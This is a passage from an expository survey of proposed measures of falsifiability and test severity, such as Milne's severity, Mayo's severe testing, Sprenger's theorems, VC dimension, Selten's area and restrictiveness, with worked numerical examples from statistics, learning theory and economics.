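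Part of the difficulty is that a probabilistic theory can be informative about the probabilities and about the outcomes. The even theory and the theory that favours slot 1 are equally informative about the probabilities, because each specifies one set of 100 probabilities and rules out all the others. But they are not equally informative about where the next ball will land, and one roll tests only their predictions about where the ball lands.

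### Severity as expected disconfirmation

Popper linked the severity of a test to the improbability of the prediction. Milne turned this into a number by asking how much a test can be expected to count against a hypothesis. For a hypothesis h and a test with possible outcomes e, the severity is

−Σ P(e) log2(P(h|e)/P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the test, P(h|e) is its probability after outcome e, and Σ is the sum over all outcomes. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 1/2, and a test can come out positive or negative. The positive outcome has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false.

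1. Each outcome has an overall probability of 1/2.
2. A positive outcome raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. The logarithm of 0.9/0.5 is about 0.85.
3. A negative outcome lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. The logarithm of 0.1/0.5 is about −2.32.
4. The average of 0.85 and −2.32 is about −0.74, so the severity is 0.74 bits.

The result is never negative, because a fall in probability changes the logarithm more than an equal rise does. It is 0 if no outcome would change the probability of the hypothesis, as when a test is completely insensitive. The table gives the severity for other cases.

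| P(positive) if h is true | P(positive) if h is false | P(h) before the test | Severity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Infinite |

The measure works well for the fair coin. Suppose we give fairness a probability of 1/2 and, if the coin is biased, treat every bias as equally likely. A single toss then has a severity of 0, because heads and tails are as likely on average from a biased coin as from a fair one. Two tosses have a severity of about 0.02 bits, because a biased coin is more likely than a fair one to land the same way twice.

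The three rows with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 describe the same test, but the severity ranges from 0.04 to 2.07 bits depending on how strongly we believed the hypothesis beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the severity equals Σ P(e) log2(P(e)/P(e|h)), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the hypothesis's predictions differ from what we expected overall. The severity is therefore small when we already believe the hypothesis, because our expectations are then close to its predictions. Vignero and Wenmackers warned against confusing informativeness with improbability that comes from a person's beliefs, and Milne's severity includes both.

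The last row shows a worse problem. If the hypothesis is true, a negative outcome is impossible, so observing one would reduce the probability of the hypothesis to 0. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, or infinite if we allow infinite values. Vignero and Wenmackers point out that the measure therefore cannot distinguish between tests that could strictly refute a theory, the kind Popper cared about most.

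Take the hypothesis that every swan on a large lake is white, and suppose that if it is false, one swan in 1,000 is black. If the hypothesis is false, observing one swan at random has a 0.1% chance of refuting it, and making 1,000 such observations has a 63% chance, although both tests have infinite severity.

We could make the scores finite by allowing for mistakes, but they would then depend mostly on how often mistakes happen. Suppose instead that, if the hypothesis is false, half the swans are black, so an observer has a 50% chance of reporting a black one. If an observer on a lake with only white swans would wrongly report a black one once in 1,000 times, looking at one swan has a severity of about 1.7 bits. With an error rate of one in a million, the severity is about 4.2 bits.

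Another option is *Hartley entropy*, which measures uncertainty by the number of hypotheses still open. With two hypotheses there is one bit of uncertainty, which disappears only when an outcome excludes one of them. If the hypothesis about the lake starts with a probability of 1/2, one observation reduces this uncertainty by 0.0005 bits on average, and 1,000 observations reduce it by 0.32 bits. Unlike Milne's measure, this ranks the visitors correctly. But every test of the fair coin, where Milne's measure works, scores 0 because no outcome excludes either hypothesis.

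A degree of falsifiability should describe a theory, but severity describes a single test of it. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold suggested to Vignero and Wenmackers that the two could be linked by defining a theory's *boldness* as the highest severity of any available test. If the only available test is the one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the hypothesis in the table has a boldness of 0.03 bits. If someone invents the test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its boldness rises to 0.74 bits.

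New instruments can therefore make a theory bolder but never less bold, which seems right. But repeating a test also raises its severity, so boldness depends on how many runs we allow. Two independent runs of the better test, for example, have a severity of 1.79 bits. Strict refutation is also still a problem, since any theory that an available test could strictly refute has infinite boldness. Vignero and Wenmackers note that if we leave those cases out, the boldest theories concentrate nearly all their probability on a single outcome, so boldness agrees with informativeness about the next outcome.

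### Which statistical hypotheses are falsifiable?

Popper dealt with the fair coin by letting scientists agree to treat highly improbable events as ruled out, but he could not say how improbable an event must be. Scientists also have to agree on which improbable events to rule out, since every sequence of 1,000 tosses is equally improbable.

Statisticians have not found a rule for deciding which results should count against a probabilistic hypothesis without making an arbitrary choice. Ronald Fisher proposed picking an event that is very improbable if the hypothesis is true, but different choices can give conflicting verdicts on the same data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added that the event should be as probable as possible if the hypothesis is false. Usually no single event meets this condition for every alternative. For example, rejecting fairness when there are too many heads is the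 best way to detect a coin that favours heads, but it would rarely detect one that favours tails.

*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* asks instead which hypotheses are falsifiable, whatever rule we use to decide that one has been refuted. A hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every limit on the chance of error, however small, there is a method of testing that meets two conditions:

- If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the method rejects it stays within the limit, however much data we collect.
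- If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the method rejects it approaches 1 as we collect more data.

"The coin is fair" meets this definition. If the limit is 5%, we can reject fairness after 100 tosses when there are fewer than 40 heads or more than 60, because a fair coin gives such a result about 3.5% of the time. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, this test rejects fairness only about 46% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, we can reject fairness when there are fewer than 469 heads or more than 531, and we will almost certainly detect the same bias. We can detect any bias with enough tosses, but smaller ones take more. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, we need about 2.6 million tosses for a 90% chance of detecting the bias.

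"The coin is biased" does not meet the definition.

1. Suppose a method rejects this hypothesis with a probability of 99% after some number of tosses of a fair coin.
2. The probability of each sequence of tosses changes only slightly if we change the probability of heads slightly.
3. The method will therefore also reject the hypothesis nearly 99% of the time if the coin lands heads 50.0000001% of the time, or some figure closer still to 50%.
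4. Such a coin is biased, so the method is almost always wrong about it.

The same reasoning explains why, in Genin's theorem, the falsifiable statistical hypotheses are the closed ones. A hypothesis is closed if, whenever probability distributions that fit it come arbitrarily close to some distribution, that distribution fits it too. "The coin is biased" is not closed, because biased coins can be arbitrarily close to a fair one, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. Similarly, "the probability of heads is at most 60%" is falsifiable but "the probability of heads is less than 60%" is not, although they differ only on whether exactly 60% is allowed.

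Genin also considers a stricter definition of falsifiability that concerns replication. Suppose a study with 100 patients has a 50% chance of detecting that a new migraine drug is better than an old one, and a repeat with 150 patients has only a 40% chance. Running the larger study would be wasteful and perhaps unethical. Some textbook tests become less likely to detect a real effect as the sample grows. Often no method can avoid such drops entirely, but we can require every drop to be smaller than a chosen limit. The same hypotheses are falsifiable with this requirement as without it, which suggests that the details of the definition don't matter much.

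This is a good answer to the claim that probabilistic theories can never be falsifiable, but it again shows only whether a theory is falsifiable, not how falsifiable it is. "The coin is fair" and "the probability of heads is between 40% and 60%, inclusive" are both falsifiable. The first implies the second and is more informative, but the theorem does not rank them.

### What it takes to pass a severe test

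Popper thought we should rely on a theory only after it has passed severe tests. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, argues that he never gave an adequate account of what makes a test severe. On the account she criticises, a theory passes a severe test if it fits the result and none of its existing rivals predicted that result. But a rival that nobody has thought of might predict it equally well. The first theory proposed to explain something has no rivals, so it could count as the best tested even if nobody has looked for its faults.

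Popper acknowledged that his measure of success in tests applied only to the results of sincere efforts to overthrow the theory, and that nobody could formalise sincerity. Requiring sincerity doesn't solve the problem, because a sincere tester with a poor instrument may still miss every error.

Mayo replaces sincerity with a property of the test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. She illustrates this with a student called Isaac, who takes an exam to show he is ready for college. Passing is good evidence that he is ready only if unprepared students rarely pass.

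Severity in this sense differs from probability. Suppose that 95% of the students at Isaac's school are ready for college, and that 40% of the ready students and 90% of the others get a low score. If Isaac gets a low score, the probability that he is ready is still about 89%. But Mayo would deny that the exam gives good evidence of his readiness, because the probability is high due to his school's high rate of readiness, not his answers.

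This kind of severity applies to a claim after a test, and it favours cautious claims. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, discuss an example of Mayo's in which a damaged plant is releasing water into a river. The water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency for wildlife. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1 degree.

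| Claim about the true average | Probability of a reading of 152 or lower if the true average is only just at the limit |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

The claim "above 153" is the most informative and has the lowest severity, because an average of exactly 153 would usually have given a higher reading. Mayo's measure therefore cannot serve as a degree of falsifiability, and she does not propose it as one. It measures how well a particular result supports a claim, whereas a degree of falsifiability should measure how risky the claim was before anyone saw the result.

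Van Dongen and colleagues think Mayo leaves out the part of Popper's idea that concerns risk. They use an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared a forecast that it will rain in Turin on three days next month with a forecast that it will rain there on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, the first forecast allows 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days out of about a billion, while the second allows one. Most people would be more impressed if the second came true.

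They also object that Mayo's severity does not take context into account. If the water were normally at 100 degrees, a reading of 152 would be reason to act, but the severity of "above 153" would still be 0.16. This seems the weaker of their objections, because the claim "above 150" would have a severity of 0.98 in either case, and that claim would be reason enough to act if the water were normally at 100 degrees.

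Van Dongen and colleagues judge a test's severity by its design, before the data come in. A test is severe if its hypotheses make specific and clearly different predictions, so that it is likely to produce strong evidence for one or the other. They measure that evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, replies that comparing two hypotheses is not enough. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly supports "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis. But it does almost nothing to rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white, so the 90% claim has hardly been tested.

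The two sides measure different things, and Popper wanted both. A specific prediction puts a theory at greater risk of being refuted, and a test that can detect many kinds of error gives good reason to trust a theory that passes it.

The fair coin also shows that Mayo's standard differs from the definition of falsifiable statistical hypotheses. Genin notes that no sequence of tosses could severely test the claim that a coin is exactly fair, because a very slightly biased coin could easily produce a sequence that fits fairness just as well. But he treats exact fairness as a model case of a falsifiable hypothesis, so he does not equate falsifiability with severe testability. On Mayo's approach, the tosses can instead test a claim such as "any bias is smaller than one percentage point".

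### Combining content and success in one score

Popper also wanted a measure of *corroboration*, or how well a theory has stood up to tests. He thought a theory should score higher both for predicting the evidence and for having high content. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, proved that no measure in a very general class can do this and also meet some other reasonable conditions.

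Popper's own formula already fails to reward content. It uses three probabilities: that of the evidence if the theory is true (x), that of the evidence overall (y) and that of the theory before the test (z). The score is

(x − y) / (x + y − xz)

Suppose two theories both imply a result that had probability 1/2. If the theories had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 before the test, their scores are about 0.45 and 0.36. The more probable theory scores higher, although Popper held that the less probable one has more content.

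Sprenger's first theorem shows that no measure based only on the three probabilities in this formula can meet both of the following conditions. The first is that a theory should score higher than an incompatible rival if it predicts the evidence at least as well, its denial predicts the evidence no better than the rival's denial does, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. The second is that a higher probability should not always raise a theory's score, so in at least one case where two theories predict the evidence equally well, the less probable one should score at least as high.

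Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.4, theory B has a probability of 0.1, and they cannot both be true. The evidence has a probability of 0.9 if either theory is true and 0.1 if neither is.

1. If A is false, either B is true or neither is. The evidence then has a probability of about 0.23.
2. If B is false, either A is true or neither is. The evidence then has a probability of about 0.46, because A is more likely to be true than B and predicts the evidence well.
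3. A and B predict the evidence equally well, but the denial of A predicts it less well than the denial of B. A must therefore score higher, although B is less probable.

The same thing happens whenever two theories, each with a probability of at most 1/2, make the evidence equally probable and more probable than it would otherwise be. If the theories are compatible, we can find an incompatible pair with the same three probabilities, and the measure must give that pair the same scores.

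The second theorem assumes that adding irrelevant evidence should not change a theory's score, and that if a theory implies the evidence, attaching an irrelevant claim to the theory should not raise its score. Sprenger's example is attaching "the chicken came before the egg" to the wave theory of light. Under these conditions, if two theories predict the evidence equally well, the less probable one cannot score higher.

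1. Suppose there is such a case. Irrelevant evidence lowers the two probabilities of the evidence, x and y, in the same proportion without changing the score, so only the ratio between them matters.
2. We can therefore find a case with the same scores in which both theories imply the evidence.
3. Attaching a suitable irrelevant claim to the more probable theory makes its probability equal to that of the less probable one. Since the score depends only on the probabilities, the longer theory now gets the higher score.
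4. Attaching an irrelevant claim has raised the theory's score, which the condition forbids.

This is the tacking problem again. If a theory can score higher because it is less probable, then adding an irrelevant claim that makes it less probable can also raise its score.

Vignero and Wenmackers take Sprenger's work to support their view that informativeness and past success cannot meaningfully be combined into one order. Their view goes further than the theorems, which cover only measures calculated from three probabilities and treat low probability as a sign of high content. A measure that assessed content in another way, such as by counting relevant elements, would fall outside the theorems, though it might have other faults. The theorems also do not rule out a measure of falsifiability, because such a measure does not have to reflect past success.

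Sprenger himself suggests giving up the assumption that the three probabilities are enough. Suppose a coin lands heads in 53% of its tosses. Any measure that uses only those probabilities compares the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the average of all possible biases, including biases that make the coin almost always land heads, which nobody considers a serious explanation of the result. He thinks it may be better to compare the fair-coin hypothesis with the bias that fits the tosses best. The score would then depend on which alternatives we list, just as a degree of falsifiability depends on which experiments we allow.

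## Do measures from statistics, learning theory and economics do the job?

When a theory fits the data well, statisticians, learning theorists and economists want to know whether it would have fitted almost any data. They fix a set of possible results and score the theory by how much of that set it could not have fitted. This score is close to Popper's empirical content, because a theory's potential falsifiers are also results it cannot fit. Adding an untestable claim such as "The Absolute is perfect" does not change the score, because it does not change which results the theory can fit. But the score depends on which set of possible results they choose.

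### Shattering points

Suppose someone claims that a straight line on a town map separates the houses that flooded from those that stayed dry, but doesn't specify the line. Three houses that do not stand in a row can be flooded or dry in eight combinations, and we can draw a suitable line for each. Learning theorists say that straight lines *shatter* these three points. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, if four houses stand at the corners of a square and the flood reached only two at opposite corners, no straight line separates those two from the others.

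The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a class of rules can shatter. For straight lines on a map, it is three. Popper's dimension, the largest number *d* for which no *d* reports can contradict the theory, looks similar. But it is two for the claim that a straight line separates flooded houses from dry ones, because two houses can never refute the claim, while three houses in a row refute it if only the middle one flooded.

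The VC dimension depends on the largest set of points that the rules can fit whatever the outcomes, while Popper's dimension depends on the smallest set of reports that can refute them, so the two numbers can be far apart. If we describe each house by 200 measurements instead of two map coordinates, and use the equivalent of a straight line in 200 dimensions, the VC dimension rises to 201. Popper's dimension stays at two, because three houses whose measurements lie on a straight line can still refute the claim.

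Applied strictly, Popper's definition also undermines his ranking of curves. Three sightings exactly in a line refute both "this orbit is a circle" and "this orbit is an ellipse", so both have dimension two. If we ignore exact alignments, since nobody can measure positions that precisely, circles have dimension three, as Popper thought. But so do ellipses, since four points can refute an ellipse.

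Vapnik and Chervonenkis also had a different purpose from Popper's: they wanted to know when a rule that fits past cases will keep working. If the VC dimension is finite, the rule that best fits a large enough random sample will probably do about as well on new cases from the same source, but there is no such general guarantee if the dimension is infinite. Popper imagined a scientist who, instead of sampling at random, looks for the cases most likely to refute a theory. Someone trying to refute the claim about the flood would go directly to houses along a straight road.

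The two approaches even disagree about universality. For Popper, extending a law to more things makes it easier to refute. But by VC dimension, the claim about the flood becomes more flexible when it covers more houses. Its VC dimension is two if it covers only the houses along one straight road, and three if it covers the whole town.

### One parameter that fits everything

The VC dimension shows why counting parameters can mislead. Suppose a theory labels each point *x* on a line as positive if sin(*bx*) is above zero and as negative if it is below. The theory has one parameter, the frequency *b*, and Popper described sine oscillations as simple. Now take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and choose any pattern of labels. We can always find a frequency that produces it:

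1. Start with the number 1.
2. Add 10 if the point 0.1 should be negative, 100 if the point 0.01 should be negative, and 1,000 if the point 0.001 should be negative.
3. Multiply the total by π and use the result as *b*.

For the pattern "negative, positive, negative", this gives *b* = 1,011π. At the three points, *bx* is then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine is negative just after an odd multiple of π and positive just after an even one, so the signs match the pattern. The method works for any number of points if we continue the series of points with 0.0001 and so on, so the VC dimension of this one-parameter theory is infinite.

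Yet a tester who can choose the points can easily refute the theory. If sin(*bx*) is positive at 1 and 2 and negative at 3, it must be negative at 4, whatever the frequency. Four observations can therefore refute the theory, while a million at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on never could.

The theory's flexibility comes from the digits of *b*, since each extra point in the series needs another digit. Limiting the precision of *b* would limit the number of patterns the theory can fit. Conversely, some classifiers have a very large number of parameters but a low VC dimension, because they use only boundaries that keep a wide margin from the data.

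### The share of results a theory cannot explain

Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, defines falsifiability as the share of hypotheses about the data that a theory cannot explain. Suppose there are *n* cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome, so that there are 2 to the power of *n* possible results. A theory is a set of predictors, and it explains a result perfectly if one of its predictors gets every case right. There are two measures:

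- *Hard falsifiability* is 1 − log2(N)/n, where N is the number of results the theory can explain perfectly.
- *Soft falsifiability* is twice the share of cases that the theory's best predictor gets wrong, averaged over all possible results.

Both measures are 0 for a theory that can fit every result and 1 for a theory with a single predictor. On average, a single predictor gets half the cases wrong, so the soft measure doubles the error to give 1.

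Suppose someone claims that the river flooded every house below a certain height and left every house above that height dry, but doesn't specify the height. With four houses at different heights, the claim fits 5 of the 16 possible results, because the boundary can lie below all the houses, above all of them or in one of the three gaps between them. Its soft falsifiability is about 0.41. The table shows its hard falsifiability as the number of houses grows.

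| Houses | Possible results | Results the claim can fit | Hard falsifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 0.65 |
| 100 | About 10^30 | 101 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | About 10^301 | 1,001 | 0.99 |

Hard falsifiability is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure inf in another form. With four houses, the claim leaves open 5 of 16 equally weighted possibilities, so it carries about 1.68 bits, and dividing by the number of houses gives 0.42. In *Falsification and future performance*, Balduzzi prefers a concrete set of inputs to possible worlds, partly on the grounds that possible-world semantics cannot quantify the information in a sentence, although Carnap and Bar-Hillel had already done this for small languages. Balduzzi adds that the possibilities come from a particular set of cases and that the score has consequences for prediction.

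A theory's *predictive risk* is how much worse the best strategy based on the theory predicts new cases than the predictor we would have picked from it with hindsight. The main theorem is that this risk is never more than 1 minus the theory's soft falsifiability. A theory is falsifiable in Balduzzi's sense if its soft falsifiability approaches 1 as the number of cases grows. Its predictive risk then approaches 0, which means that the theory is *learnable*. For the claim about heights, the theorem guarantees a predictive risk of at most 28 percentage points after 1,000 houses and less than 4 after 100,000.

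This gives some support to a theory that has both ruled out a lot and fitted the data. Popper never managed to provide such support, since he denied that past success makes a theory more reliable. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Balduzzi also considers a setting in which nature is an adversary that reacts to our predictions, where we can infer nothing definite about a theory's future accuracy from its record.

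The theorem also does not show whether a theory is good. "Every house flooded" has one predictor, so its falsifiability is 1 and its predictive risk is 0, even if the whole town stayed dry, in which case it explains and predicts equally badly.

### Bayesian model comparison

Bayesian model comparison scores a theory by the probability it gave to the observed data, which is the theory's *likelihood*. The probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1, so a theory that spreads its probability over more results assigns less to each.

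If the first two pundits spread probability evenly over their forecast ranges of 4,900 to 5,100 and 4,000 to 6,000, the first forecast has a density of 1/200 throughout its range and the second has 1/2,000. The first forecast therefore has ten times the likelihood of the second if the index ends at 5,050, but zero likelihood if it ends at 5,300.

Nemenman (2015), in *A mathematical framework for falsifiability*, argues that scientists do not need falsifiability as a separate requirement. The background was a dispute about inflationary cosmology, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. The physicist Paul Steinhardt had argued that a version implying many universes was unfalsifiable because it could explain both positive and negative results from the BICEP2 experiment.

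According to Nemenman, an unfalsifiable theory gives all possible data sets the same probability, while a falsifiable theory excludes some and so gives the others more probability. If the falsifiable theory fits the data, each experiment makes it more probable relative to the unfalsifiable one. Suppose we initially believe that the second pundit's method is a million times more probable than the first's, and both forecasts come true every year. The first method gains a factor of ten each year, so the two are equally probable after six years, and the first is 100 times more probable after eight.

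Nemenman takes an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Evolution could not produce fossil rabbits in the Precambrian, long before the first mammals, whereas creationism is compatible with any fossil record. The record we have therefore favours evolution, and nobody needs to reject creationism in advance as unscientific.

This argument is invalid because a theory that permits all results may assign them unequal probabilities or none at all. "The market will fluctuate" permits almost every course of the index but specifies no probabilities. To calculate its likelihood, we have to supply the probabilities ourselves, and then we are testing them along with the forecast.

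Even when both theories supply probabilities, the comparison does not measure how falsifiable they are, because it depends on what happened. If the index ends at 5,300, the first forecast scores zero, but it is as falsifiable as before. Nemenman also acknowledges that the method could reject a true but unfalsifiable theory.

Comparing the two forecasts removes one arbitrary choice, the scale on which we record the index. If we switch to a logarithmic scale, the densities that the forecasts give to 5,050 change by the same factor, so the first is still ten times the second. But a pundit who spreads probability evenly over a logarithmic scale makes a slightly different forecast from one who spreads it evenly over points.

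### Hit rate minus area

Economists often test theories that permit some outcomes and exclude others without giving probabilities. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examines a simple score for such theories, which the economist Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker had introduced in 1983:

m = r − a

Here *r* is the *hit rate*, the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and *a* is the *area*, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory permits. A theory that permits everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that permits nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. If outcomes are spread evenly, a theory that permits an arbitrary fifth of them will be right about a fifth of the time, so it scores about 0. The score has the same form as Levi's equally weighted average of probability and informativeness, except that it uses an observed frequency instead of a probability.

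Economists still use the measure. *Theory as data compression* (2026) applies it to models of how people weigh their own payoffs against those of others. In an experiment with eight possible outcomes, one model permits only one of them, so its area is 1/8, or 0.125. Of the 96 subjects, 13 chose that outcome, a hit rate of 0.135, so this very precise model scores only about 0.01, hardly better than chance.

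*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) scores models by both the difference *r* − *a* and the ratio *r*/*a*, where the hit rate *r* is the share of human subjects whose choices a model explains perfectly and the area *a* is the same share for synthetic subjects. The two scores can rank models differently. A model that explains 90% of human subjects and 50% of synthetic subjects has a difference of 0.4 and a ratio of 1.8, while a model that explains 20% and 5% has a difference of only 0.15 but a ratio of 4.

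Only the area resembles a degree of falsifiability, because we can calculate it before seeing any data. It depends on the experiment as well as on the theory. Economists often test whether a shopper's choices are consistent with stable preferences with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Roughly, if a shopper buys one basket when another was affordable, they must not later buy the other when the first costs less. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), the area is the share of all possible spending patterns that satisfy this axiom, with every way of dividing the budget equally likely.

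Suppose a shopper spends £6 on apples and bread in each of two weeks. Apples cost £1 and loaves £2 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second.

1. Two apples and two loaves cost £6 in either week. A shopper who buys fewer than two apples in the first week therefore chooses a basket that would cost less than £6 in the second week.
2. The same is true the other way round of a shopper who buys fewer than two loaves in the second week.
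3. A shopper who does both violates the axiom, since each basket was affordable, with money left over, in the week when the shopper bought the other.
4. Each of these happens when the shopper spends less than a third of the budget on the cheaper item. If all divisions of the budget are equally likely, this has a probability of 1/3 in each week, so the axiom excludes 1/9 of the possible data and its area is 8/9.

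Now suppose that prices stay the same and the shopper spends £6 in the first week and £12 in the second. The shopper could not have afforded the second basket in the first week, so no choices can violate the axiom and its area is 1. The assumption of stable preferences is the same in both experiments, but only the previous one can refute it.

Psychologists have a similar measure. In 2015 Vladislav Veksler, Christopher Myers and Kevin Gluck proposed *model flexibility analysis*, which measures the share of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. They hoped it would show how persuasive a good fit is. Evans, Howard and colleagues disagreed in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (2017).

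One difficulty with any share of this kind is that we have to divide the possible patterns into cells before counting them. Suppose people perform two tasks that each take up to one second. One model predicts that both tasks take exactly the same time, and another predicts that both take less than 0.3 seconds.

| Size of each cell | Share of cells for "the same time" | Share of cells for "both under 0.3 seconds" |
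|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × 0.1 seconds | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 × 0.01 seconds | 1% | 9% |

With large cells, "the same time" is slightly more flexible, but with small ones it is far less flexible. As the cells shrink, its share approaches 0, as does the share of any other model whose predictions form a line or curve.

Einsiedler (2026) makes the same objection to Selten's area in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. Most economic theories are formulas with a few adjustable parameters. Their predictions take up no volume in the space of possible data, just as a line takes up no area on a page, so every such theory counts as maximally restrictive. Universal laws in an unlimited domain have a similar problem, since they all have a cont of 1.

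### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang avoid the problem in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026) by measuring how close a theory can come to possible data. For example, they compare two models of an outcome that lies between 0 and 1 in each of two situations. One model requires the outcome to be higher in the second situation. The other divides the square of possible pairs of outcomes into a fine grid and permits every other cell. Both models permit exactly half of the square's area. But every pair that the grid model excludes is very close to one it permits, so slightly inaccurate data could hardly count against it.

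Their measure, *restrictiveness*, takes four steps:

1. Choose the *eligible* data, meaning the possible data that satisfy some background rules.
2. Draw many synthetic data sets at random from the eligible data.
3. Fit the theory to each synthetic data set and record the remaining error.
4. Divide the average error by that of a simple baseline.

A restrictiveness score of 0 means that the theory can fit all eligible data, and a score of 1 means that it fits no better than the baseline. The model that requires a higher outcome in the second situation scores about 0.30, and the grid model about 0.02. A theory cannot fit any data set better than a more general theory that it entails, so it never scores lower, at least for a fixed set of eligible data.

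The main application concerns *certainty equivalents*. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount that seems just as good to them as the lottery. The baseline predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout. *Cumulative prospect theory* adds one curve for how people value money and another for how they weigh probabilities. Under the background rules, a certainty equivalent must lie between the lottery's two prizes and must never fall when the prizes or the odds improve.

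The theory has several versions, each with a different set of free parameters. The next table comes from Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), an earlier version of the work that averages the errors slightly differently. *Completeness* is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves on real data, here from 25 lotteries.

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
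|---|---|---|
| Value of money, and shape and height of the probability curve | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Value of money, and shape of the probability curve | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Shape and height of the probability curve | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value of money | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full theory has only three parameters, but its error on the synthetic data is less than a third of the baseline's. Its excellent fit to real data is therefore less impressive than it looks. Fixing the curve for money makes the theory much more restrictive and lowers its completeness only slightly. The published version also covers *disappointment aversion*, a rival two-parameter theory that is substantially more restrictive than prospect theory. Its completeness is only 27%, however, so it rules out a lot of behaviour that people show.

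Parameter counts are again a poor guide to how restrictive a model is. In the same work, two models of how people play an unfamiliar game are almost equally restrictive, although one has two parameters and the other has one.

The method needs only synthetic data, so it also works for procedures whose assumptions nobody can write down. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, give a procedure examples from a simulated rule and measure how well it recovers the rule, and they apply this test to large language models. A language model that answers directly and an AI agent that writes and runs code predict certainty equivalents almost equally well, but the agent is substantially less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory predicts about as well as the language models and is more restrictive. The score applies to the whole procedure, including the prompt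 and the number of examples, so two procedures that use the same language model can score differently.

### Theories with their usual parameter values

Restrictiveness treats a theory as the set of all its possible parameter values, but Einsiedler points out that economists seldom think of theories this way. They usually assume, for example, that the value function for money in prospect theory is nearly linear. Einsiedler therefore adds to the theory a probability distribution over its parameters, based on an earlier review of published estimates. One then draws parameter values from this distribution and checks how well they predict, instead of fitting the theory to new data.

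With parameter values drawn from the literature, prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it achieves when researchers fit it to the data. Expected utility theory keeps 85% and disappointment aversion 3%. The formulas alone exclude little conceivable behaviour, but the distributions of parameter values exclude most of what the formulas allow. When Einsiedler includes the distributions, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

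This is a real gain in content, since "prospect theory with parameters near these values" claims more than "prospect theory with some parameters". But these are different theories, and only the first becomes more precise as researchers publish more estimates. Anyone who reports a degree of falsifiability for prospect theory has to specify which one they mean.

Einsiedler's completeness measure resembles Bayesian model comparison, because both score a theory on what it predicted before anyone fitted it to the data. But they differ in how they treat parameter values that fit the data badly. Suppose a theory holds two parameter values to be equally plausible, and the data have a probability of 1/2 on one and 1/512 on the other. Bayesian comparison averages the probabilities, which gives about 1/4. When errors follow a bell curve, Einsiedler's measure in effect averages their logarithms, which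 is equivalent to a probability of 1/32. A theory that spreads its plausibility over values with very different predictions therefore loses more on Einsiedler's measure. Restrictiveness is a separate score that requires no observed outcomes.

Einsiedler also tries to account for universality, which a score based on a single data set misses. If the data cover only planets, "all heavenly bodies move in circles" and "all planets move in circles" get the same score. Einsiedler requires the domains each theory covers to be stated, such as choices over gains and choices over losses. Only those domains count towards the theory's total, so a wider theory can score higher. The analyst decides how much weight each domain gets.

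### Grading psychological theories without numbers

Glöckner and Betsch (2011), in *The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making*, apply Popper's universality and precision to theories of how people decide. They compare two theories of choice between gambles. The first predicts that people choose the gamble with the highest average payout. The second, the *priority heuristic*, predicts that people choose the gamble with the better worst outcome, but it applies only when the average payouts are fairly similar and neither gamble is better in every respect. The first theory is more universal because it covers all choices between gambles. It becomes more precise if it also predicts that people will be more confident when the average payouts differ more.

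Some popular theories score low on these measures. "Some people sometimes use strategy X" has no empirical content, because no number of people using other strategies can refute it. A theory that people choose from an open-ended toolbox of strategies has none either, since its defenders can explain any behaviour by adding a new tool. A fixed set of strategies gives the theory some content, but it may still be imprecise if it does not specify when people use each one. Replacing "some people" with "more than 50% of people, under these conditions" also makes a claim testable.

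In this approach too, how researchers set the parameters matters more than how many there are. For Glöckner and Betsch, a utility theory with fixed parameters is just as simple as a rule of thumb with none. The same holds if researchers measure the parameters separately, for example by testing each person's attitude to risk beforehand. But if they fit the parameters to the choices they want to explain, the theory becomes less precise.

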